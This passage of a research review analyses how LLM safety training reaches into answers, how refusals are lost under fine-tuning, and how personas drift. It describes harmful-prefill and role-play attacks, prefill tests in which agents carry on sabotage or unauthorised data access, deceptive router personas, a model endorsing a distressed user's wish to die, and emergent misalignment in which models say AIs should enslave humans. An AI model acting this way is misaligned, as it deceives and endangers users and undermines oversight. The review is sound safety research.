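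Bach and colleagues provide stronger evidence by lowering the scores of tokens the base model favoured during generation, in proportion to the gap between the base and fine-tuned models. When answers began with a harmful four-token opening, the rate of harmful completions fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most general benchmark scores changed by only a point or two, though ToxiGen fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The correction amplifies whatever change fine-tuning had already made at each position, so its success suggests that training had shifted predictions for later tokens in the right direction, but too weakly to alter the outcome. That looks more like incomplete convergence to the posterior than a complete absence of training beyond the opening.

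Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different reason for the weak signal. They gave base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both refusals and harmful answers, and measured the probability of each next token. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high. When a model already predicts a token confidently, training on that token produces only a small gradient, so examples of refusals mainly teach the model to begin refusing. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but the measured probabilities level off at around a half, so the proof describes a tendency rather than a strict limit.

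Lyu and colleagues' explanation fits the Bayesian formula well for refusals, because the base model can already finish them and training has little to change. It also accounts for the model's failure to recover, since ordinary refusal data has no examples in which the answer must change course.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, disputes the premise that a model that fails to recover has fallen short of the optimum. For the standard objective, expected harm plus a KL penalty, the paper proves that the harm term's gradient at each token depends on how much the choice of that token changes the finished answer's expected harm. If the first k tokens settle how harmful an answer is, that gradient is zero at later tokens, however long or well developers train. This is consistent with the token-level rule, since V is constant after those first k tokens. A shallow model could therefore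 be an exact posterior.

Whether this rescues exact inference depends on the reward, which must score an answer that breaks off after one harmful sentence as badly as one that gives complete instructions. A person or reward model judging the whole answer would probably score the first higher. Young also has a result for the less extreme case, in which later tokens matter a little and the KL from the base is correspondingly small. But that result applies when the harm term is weak compared with the penalty, and it averages over prefixes the model itself produces. It therefore doesn't imply that the ideal model changes little after a harmful opening it would almost never write. The question remains open for Llama-2-Chat because its developers have not published the alignment pipeline.

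Most of this evidence fits the account of safety training in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024). Li and Kim propose that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and that this choice amounts to a simple yes-or-no classification. A small part of the network can then be enough to make that choice. They class about 1.3% to 1.4% of the units in their models as critical to safety, and report that freezing certain safety-critical components helps a model stay safe when it learns new tasks.

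If the hypothesis is right, the base's ability to carry out either choice should survive, as it does in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. This is reweighting in the sense used here, but a single choice at the start of an answer is a poor approximation to the posterior, which would be updated at every token. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025) tests a remedy. It adds an explicit safety classification of both the request and the answer so far, which is repeated during generation and influences the tokens that follow. The paper reports much better resistance to several kinds of attack, with less than 20% overhead.

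### Training on answers that start badly

Qi and colleagues tested whether shallow alignment comes from a fixed limit on how far gradients reach, in which case new data would not help much. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further SFT on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the model to refuse from the start, and otherwise to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included ordinary instructions with its original answers.

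| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Harmful completions before | Harmful completions after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The KL from the base also rose on the later tokens of harmful answers. As Qi and colleagues note, KL doesn't show the direction of a change, so the completion rates are better evidence that the model became safer. The model also improved against two other kinds of attack, neither of which supplies any part of the answer. Their success rates on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. General ability hardly changed. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 46.3 to 46.6, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

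This shows that how far safety training reaches into an answer depends on the examples used. On these tests, 256 sets of safety data were enough to teach the network to recover. But Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's original training data, so they started from a finished chat model and did not show what would happen if developers included such examples from the beginning. The extra training also did not protect the model against a separate weakness, later fine-tuning on harmful data.

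In a related experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model to refuse after exactly 50 harmful tokens, then varied the length of the harmful opening. The model completed 3.8% of answers harmfully after 25 tokens, 9.0% after 50, 13.2% after 75 and 20.9% after 100. A comparison model trained only on ordinary refusals did so in 75% to 84% of cases. The model could therefore recover from longer openings than those in its training data, but less reliably. Recovery also carried over only partly to harmful text elsewhere in an answer, which is evidence against the idea that the model had learned a general rule to avoid harm at every token.

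Training in stages, like adding new examples, can make safety training reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version, measuring how strongly each model suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Even standard DPO had some effect well past the opening, so "a few tokens deep" means that most of the change, but not all of it, is in the first few tokens.

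Young derives an objective that would produce deep alignment by penalising the model whenever it fails to start recovering from a harmful prefix. The prefixes come from a separate source, so they need not occur in the model's own answers. Beyond the point where harm is settled, the solution has the Bayesian form, in which the log-odds of starting to recover equal the base's log-odds plus the strength of the penalty at that position. If the base would start to recover at a given token 1% of the time, a penalty of 5 nats raises this to 60%. The prior still matters, but the penalty supplies evidence at positions where the ordinary objective supplied almost none.

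### Recovery in newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and several newer open models of similar size did worse in tests by Bach and colleagues. They used longer harmful openings than in their four-token experiment and measured how often each model went on harmfully, before and after their own additional training. That training penalised base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts:

| Chat model | Harmful completions before | Harmful completions after |
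|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Qwen-3-8B, a model from 2025, was thus almost defenceless once an answer had begun harmfully. After the extra training, 196 of its 384 answers were safe and included reasoning about safety, compared with 9 before. The large differences in the last column also suggest that the same training recipe reaches further into an answer in some models than in others.

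Large commercial models do better on a different test. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used 500 synthetic records of AI agents engaged in serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research or gaining unauthorised access to data. They cut each record off late in the misconduct, presented the earlier actions to a model as its own, and had another model judge whether it carried on. These models avoided continuing the misconduct at the following rates:

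| Model | Did not continue the misconduct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 94% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | about 92% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | about 76% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 58% |

For models from OpenAI and Anthropic, release date was a better predictor than size of how often a model avoided further misconduct. Claude 4.5 Haiku did better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger but older, and Wang and colleagues think Haiku's more recent safety training probably explains the difference. Models that avoided further misconduct usually did not acknowledge that the earlier actions were wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus acknowledged this in about 48% of cases, Claude 4.5 Haiku in about 38%, and most models in fewer than 10%.

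These rates are not directly comparable with those for Llama and Qwen. An agent's record contains many complete actions, and the model can naturally change course in its next message, whereas a harmful opening stops partway through an answer. A model might also recognise that someone else wrote the earlier messages. When the researchers asked Claude 4.5 Opus afterwards, in 88% of cases it said that the messages were not its own. They had no genuine records of misconduct by the same model, so they could not tell how often it would disown its own actions. If it behaves well only because it spots inserted text, the test overstates how well it would recover from a real mistake.

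Another experiment in the paper suggests that recognition is not the whole explanation. The researchers inserted reasoning that argued against a model's usual answer, first on trivial preferences and then on questions about ethics and AI behaviour. Claude 4.5 Opus returned to its usual answer more often on the serious questions (86.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% on the trivial ones), even though it was worse at detecting the inserted text there (52.7% accuracy, compared with 67.2%, where guessing would give 50%).

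An exact posterior would produce high recovery rates, but so would training on examples of recovery. Telling these explanations apart would require the base models and reward functions behind these systems, which their developers do not publish. Researchers with that access could look for false starts like those in the worked example. A model close to the exact optimum should sometimes begin a harmful answer unprompted and then correct itself, at a rate they could calculate from the base model.

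## Loss of refusals under further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model again, for example to suit it to customer service or programming. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that this can weaken the model's refusals, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. The model may be reverting to its pretrained prior, but refusals could also be easy to lose for reasons that have little to do with pretraining.

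### The 2023 finding and how it stands now

Qi and colleagues tested two chat models on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions from the previous section, before and after fine-tuning them for one epoch on ordinary instruction-following data.

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First instruction dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% |
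| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second instruction dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | First instruction dataset | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Second instruction dataset | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Instructions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

Openly harmful examples had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning on a hundred of them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%, although developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. To explain the effect of harmless data, Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it.

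The finding still holds for small open models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 ordinary examples. On the same benchmark, harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen. The training was different and did wider damage, lowering Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. The results therefore don't show that newer models are more fragile.

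Fine-tuning also weakens refusals with other kinds of data and in other kinds of models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics makes models substantially less safe, though less so than training on harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning suppresses refusals in audio models but leaves their ability to detect harm intact. Guo and colleagues leave open whether frontier-scale models are as fragile.

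The refusals are also easy to restore. After the 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% in both of the models that Guo and colleagues tested. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training. This looks like reweighting, since ten examples could hardly have rebuilt the ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

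Guo and colleagues also copied the activity of the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than the restoration described above. The final layer determines the next token almost directly, so copying its activity would have recovered most of the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

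### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the loss to a general property of language models, which they call elasticity. A model is elastic if a simple procedure can return it close to its pre-alignment state with far less data than the alignment training used. They divide elasticity into resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that distribution faster when trained in the opposite direction.

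Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, and it has five steps:

1. Good prediction allows short codes. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so training to predict a dataset is the same as training to compress it.
2. A dataset forms a tree of possible answers that branches at each token. A larger model can represent the tree exactly to a greater depth.
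3. A model trained on several datasets together learns their average, weighted by size. If there are k times as much pretraining data as alignment data, pretraining gets k times the weight.
4. A small third dataset, representing later fine-tuning, joins the mixture and slightly changes how well the model compresses the other two.
5. The change per example is about k times as large for the alignment data as for the pretraining data.

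If k is 1,000, a change that hardly affects the model's fit to its pretraining data would affect its fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The amount of data in each dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on each of three datasets and saved three successive versions of each model. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones (forwards), and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This is a weak test, because the loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training backwards would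 give a lower loss even without any pull towards pretraining.

In a test of rebound, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe conversations in the other. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but after a small amount of negative training their scores had fallen faster, and to a lower level, than those of models with less. The decline then slowed.

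Rebound also grew with size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Film-review tests on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the effect too. In TinyLlama, a small open model with published intermediate checkpoints, rebound increased as pretraining went from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

These experiments show that the fine-tuned behaviour reverses quickly, but not whether the model is returning to its pretrained behaviour. The negative examples teach the model to be negative, so its score should fall whether or not pretraining has any pull. Larger and longer-trained models may also learn more from a few examples. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on negative film reviews first and positive ones second, with larger models again changing more.

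### What the compression theorem assumes

The theorem models joint training on a union of datasets, where the pretraining data remain part of the objective throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning comes after pretraining and does not use the pretraining data, so its loss does not reward the model for compressing them. The pretraining data affect fine-tuning only through the starting weights. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a force proportional to the amount of pretraining data.

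The mixture is also a poor model of an aligned assistant. With k at 1,000, it would take about one answer in 1,001 from the alignment data, whereas a real chat model refuses most harmful requests. Post-training can have this much effect because it comes last and concentrates on particular kinds of prompt, and the mixture accounts for neither. Ji and colleagues also list as a limitation their assumption about how probability is spread over the answers in each dataset.

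The theorem also has a problem with its signs. It states that both rates of change are positive, which Ji and colleagues read as new data harming the model's fit to both old datasets, and the alignment data much more. But before the new data arrive, the mixture is already the distribution that gives the two old datasets the shortest total code. Near a minimum, a small change leaves the total almost the same, so

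n₁ ΔL₁ + n₂ ΔL₂ ≈ 0

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets and L₁ and L₂ are their average code lengths. If one average rises, the other must fall. The factor of k survives, since ΔL₂ ≈ −k ΔL₁, but the direction depends on the new data. New data that resemble the pretraining text worsen the fit to the alignment data, while new examples of refusals improve it. The theorem does not show that fine-tuning in general drives a model back to its pretrained distribution.

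### Whether Bayes' rule predicts easy loss

It might seem that a strong prior must soon reassert itself under the Bayesian view. However, this doesn't follow directly, because evidence adds up on the log-odds scale:

final log-odds = base log-odds + evidence from post-training + evidence from later fine-tuning

In the first worked example, the base model's odds of a harmful answer were 1.5 to 1, a log-odds of 0.4. Post-training then supplied ten nats of evidence against harm, which lowered the log-odds to −9.6. Returning to 0.4 takes ten nats of evidence in the other direction, however much text went into pretraining, because the 0.4 already reflects the pretraining data.

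A few examples can therefore undo safety training only if each carries far more weight than the original examples did. If 10,000 safety examples supplied the ten nats, they contributed an average of 0.001 nats each. To cancel those ten nats, 100 later examples would have to contribute an average of 0.1 nats each, or 100 times as much.

Openly harmful answers could plausibly provide that much evidence, but it is harder to see how harmless ones could. Suppose the speaker is either someone who complies with every request or a cautious assistant who refuses harmful requests and, by mistake, 1% of ordinary ones. Each answer to an ordinary request favours the first speaker by 1 to 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so 100 such answers provide only one nat. For them to provide ten, the cautious assistant would have to refuse nearly 10% of ordinary requests.

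The style of the new examples could supply the rest of the evidence. If they are written in a way the cautious assistant would rarely write, one long answer could provide several nats of evidence against that speaker, whatever the answer's topic.

Harmless examples differ greatly in how much they weaken refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on different sets of 3,000 examples from one ordinary dataset. The rate of harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that produced the largest gradients, meaning those that called for the biggest changes to the model, and to 5.8% with examples near the median. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues propose leaving out the most damaging examples as a defence.

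The number of safety examples is also a poor measure of their evidence. Before the ordinary fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues gave some copies of each model extra safety training on either 256 examples or about 10,000. If every example carried the same weight, the larger set would supply about 39 times as much evidence. Both sets brought harmful answers down to 0%, and then the same 100 ordinary examples had these effects:

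| Model | Harmful answers, 256 safety examples | Harmful answers, 10,000 safety examples | Difference in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7% | 59.6% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 67.5% | 0.2 |

The nearly 10,000 additional examples therefore added little protection. This is probably because answers that a model already predicts well produce only a small gradient. After the first few hundred refusals, further ones barely change the weights, though an unfamiliar answer can still change them. If safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, further fine-tuning would also have less to undo.

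The restoration results show that a single example can have a lot of weight. If all 330 prompts are treated alike, the drop from 85.7% harmful answers to none is a shift of at least 6.5 nats, or more than 0.6 nats on average for each of the ten safety examples. But this training may have moved the model further per example than Bayes' rule allows, because supervised fine-tuning often repeats the same examples and its objective has no term for the prior. The easy loss of refusals is therefore compatible with the Bayesian view, but the explanation comes from the extra assumptions about example weight and training.

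If models had a special pull towards their pretrained distribution, refusals should also take few examples to remove and many to restore. Guo and colleagues needed only a tenth as many examples to restore refusals as to weaken them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the examples that restored refusals were about refusals and those that weakened them were not, but it doesn't support a one-way pull.

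### Rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without giving pretraining a special role. They define an alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and calculate how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, with one-token answers and no generalisation between tokens, the change is proportional to

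S(1 − S) × [ D − S N₊ + (1 − S) N₋ ]

D, the driving force, measures how much more the training data overlap with the model's aligned answers than with its non-aligned answers. N₊ is the chance that two aligned answers drawn from the model are identical, so it is high when those answers vary little. N₋ is the same quantity for non-aligned answers. The two terms containing N make up the rebound force.

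Suppose a model gives aligned answers 95% of the time and always refuses in the same words, while its harmful answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities. The rebound force is then about −0.95. If the model divides its refusals equally among ten wordings, the force shrinks to about −0.09. When the two kinds of answer are equally narrow, the force pushes S toward 50%, so it raises S when S is below 50%.

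This formula does not include the base model's distribution. The rebound force arises because training on new answers takes probability away from the model's current answers. If the training data exactly match the model's own answers, D cancels the rebound force and nothing changes. Pretraining can still matter indirectly, through the starting answers and how the network generalises.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, which they first trained briefly on ordinary instructions. When they trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, the safety rate quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. They also tried the opposite, training first on harmful advice that produced emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad examples) and then on good advice. The misalignment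 rate dropped sharply within a few steps of the switch.

Another experiment varied how narrow the training refusals were, from a single fixed sentence to refusals rewritten in ten styles. Among models that started at the same safety rate, those trained on narrower sets lost safety faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This agrees with the theory, although Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces themselves, which is infeasible in networks of this size. The theory covers only small steps of supervised fine-tuning and assumes that the way training on one answer affects others stays fairly stable.

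Reversing fine-tuning does not erase its effects. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back until the behaviour returned to its original rate, and then repeated the first stage. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. They call this the rehearsal priming effect and found it for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews.

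They also measured how well the reversed models predicted the text from the first stage. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the base model's average log-probability per token on the safe answers was −1.376. After 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal of the behaviour, it was −1.152, and after 1,024 steps and a reversal it was −1.041. This trend held in every run for safety and film reviews, but was noisier for misalignment. Two models can therefore do equally well on a safety test but differ in how quickly they would relearn to refuse.

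A model can therefore return to the base model's rate of harmful answers without returning to the base model's distribution. Huang and colleagues consider their results compatible with some pull towards pretraining, but such a pull can't explain why the remaining differences grow with the length of earlier training. The results also weaken the claim that models resist alignment in particular, because misaligned models lose their new behaviour quickly too.

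Bach and colleagues provide more direct evidence for a return to pretraining. They measured how far models were from their pretrained and aligned versions after harmless fine-tuning on 3,000 examples:

| Model | Training examples | KL, pretrained version | KL, aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
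| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples that damaged safety most also left the models closest to their pretrained versions. This partly supports elasticity, but it has a simpler explanation. The training answers may resemble pretraining text more than they resemble a chat model's usual answers. Learning them would then bring the model closer to its base even if it had retained no tendency to return there.

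Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones. The gradients of high-gradient examples pointed that way slightly more than those of other examples in parts of the final layer, but no more in the middle layers. The researchers call this support preliminary. A stronger test would change the pretraining data, keep the fine-tuning the same and check whether the model ended up in a different state.

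### Whether a KL penalty preserves refusals

If further training weakens refusals by moving the model away from its aligned distribution, a KL penalty should help preserve them. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, using supervised fine-tuning with or without a KL penalty, or reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction.

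Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted under supervised fine-tuning and 3 under reinforcement learning. Under supervised fine-tuning, 28 scores improved and 30 got worse, so the changes don't look like a general decline in behaviour.

For two of the models, Elcock and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and recorded 112 more detailed results:

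| Penalty β in supervised fine-tuning | Average change (percentage points) | Clearly shifted results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty roughly halved the average change. This is good evidence that anchoring preserves existing behaviour, since the comparison varied β within one training method. The effect also generalised to some extent, since the model's behaviour changed less on unrelated tests even though the penalty presumably applied to the mathematics and programming examples used in training. The Bayesian formula alone does not guarantee this generalisation.

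However, the penalty anchored each model to its aligned chat version, not to its pretrained base. It preserved refusals because the chat version already refused, but also reduced some beneficial changes. A penalty towards the base would favour whatever the base does with harmful requests. The last aligned version is therefore the most important prior for a developer adapting a finished model.

Reinforcement learning still preserved more than supervised fine-tuning, even when supervised fine-tuning used the strongest penalty. This difference is harder to interpret because either of two features of the reinforcement learning could limit the drift. Elcock and colleagues say it is anchored by a KL term, and it also trains the model on its own answers, which already have its usual style and habits. Repeating the reinforcement learning without the KL term, which the Olmo 3 recipe also omits, would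 separate the two effects.

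## Personas learned in pretraining and how they return

Refusing is only one habit of the Assistant, the character that a chat model plays by default. Speaker conditioning, the claim that fine-tuning updates hypotheses about who is speaking, applies to the whole character. If this claim is right, the other speakers that a base model can imitate remain available after post-training, and a suitable prompt or a little more training should bring them back.

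### The persona selection model

A network that continues a story about two colleagues who want the same job has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues build their persona selection model on this observation. They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

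This view predicts that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its system prompt confidential. They could train it to say either that it doesn't know of any system prompt or that it can't share the prompt. Both answers keep the prompt confidential, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to produce an assistant that is more willing to lie about other things.

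Part of their evidence is that a model can learn a fact about a character and then act on it. In one experiment they cite, researchers fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Other evidence comes from features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to a concept. Features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm are active when a model reads about people with those traits, and strengthening the same features in an assistant makes it show those traits. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find them disproportionately often.

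### Whether anything besides the persona has goals

If the persona explains everything, an assistant with a good character is safe. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know whether it does, and they set out several possibilities:

- Operating system: the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.
- Router: post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks, and this choice can serve a goal that no character has.
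- Shoggoth: the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask. The name comes from a fictional monster.
- Actor: another human-like character is playing the Assistant and may distort the part.
- Narrative: the network simulates a whole story, and in that story a helpful assistant may later turn bad.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the router, the least familiar of these, with two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the assistant deceives its users even though neither character lies, so checking the characters' honesty would not reveal the problem.

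There are two main reasons to expect a fine-tuned model to have few goals outside its persona. Post-training may add little that is new, and a network that can already simulate people with goals can fit the training data most simply by reusing that ability. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, since networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, but they saw no sign in 2025 that their account had become less useful.

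The available observations do not settle whether the network has acquired preferences or the Assistant's traits have carried over to other speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the heading and first step of a document on making anthrax, with no chat formatting. A pure text predictor would have continued the list. Like the coin flips described earlier, this suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines, but it is consistent with both explanations.

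### Human habits and science-fiction goals

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues explain these cases as traces of the human speakers in pretraining text. The blazer claim is better evidence for this explanation than the sugar answer, because people write some of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and might naturally say "our ancestors", but it is hard to see why any developer would reward an assistant for claiming to own clothes.

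Fine-tuned models also show traces of fictional AI systems. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and stopped just before naming the goal. The model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories and essays about AI takeover. This suggests that the model took the goal's content from pretraining, since post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. It isn't evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the supplied words presupposed one.

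Sometimes the Assistant disappears and no other character replaces it. When users ask some assistants to repeat a word many times, the output eventually breaks down into text that resembles pretraining data.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model is from its default character at a given moment. They told three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles such as consultant, hermit and ghost. They recorded each model's average internal activity as it answered the same 240 questions in each role and as itself. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the default character, and called the resulting direction in the space of internal activity the Assistant Axis. It closely matched the direction along which the roles differed most. Reviewers and consultants were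 near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were at the other.

The axis seems to predate post-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the chat version's answers, its activations separated the roles along almost the same directions. Lu and colleagues then added the axis from chat models to the activations of two base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". This produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about religious callings. Post-training therefore appears to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human professionals and added the idea of being an AI later.

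To see when models leave this region, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chat models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case study, a distressed user told Llama 3.3 70B that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea.

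Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift, but the model may be working out afresh from each message what kind of speaker would reply to it, rather than gradually drifting from its persona. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. This is roughly what we would expect if the model started afresh each time. However, each message also depends on the conversation so far, so these results don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

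Distance from the Assistant also predicted harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The character still mattered, because the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues stopped the models' activity from falling below a typical value on the axis, harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, so drift may look different in current commercial systems.

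### Emergent misalignment

An unwanted character can also return through training, even when the training data contain no such character. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

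These figures depend a good deal on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Misaligned answers also became more common when Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of code.

The effect did not appear in two control experiments, which are more informative than the rates. One used secure code for training, and the other used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class on security. The answers in this second control were the same as those that produced the effect, so the code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intent the answers imply.

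### How twenty examples can change the speaker

Speaker conditioning turns this suggestion into arithmetic. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious speaker is 1.5 times as likely as a well-meaning one to give each insecure answer. Every example then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and twenty of them give

(1/99) × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 34 to 1

| Examples | Odds of a malicious speaker | Probability |
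|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 to 13 | 7% |
| 10 | 1 to 1.7 | 37% |
| 15 | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 20 | 34 to 1 | 97% |

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code. A well-meaning assistant is as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the ratio is 1 for every example and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

Developers use this idea in inoculation prompting. They request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the behaviour implies nothing bad about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

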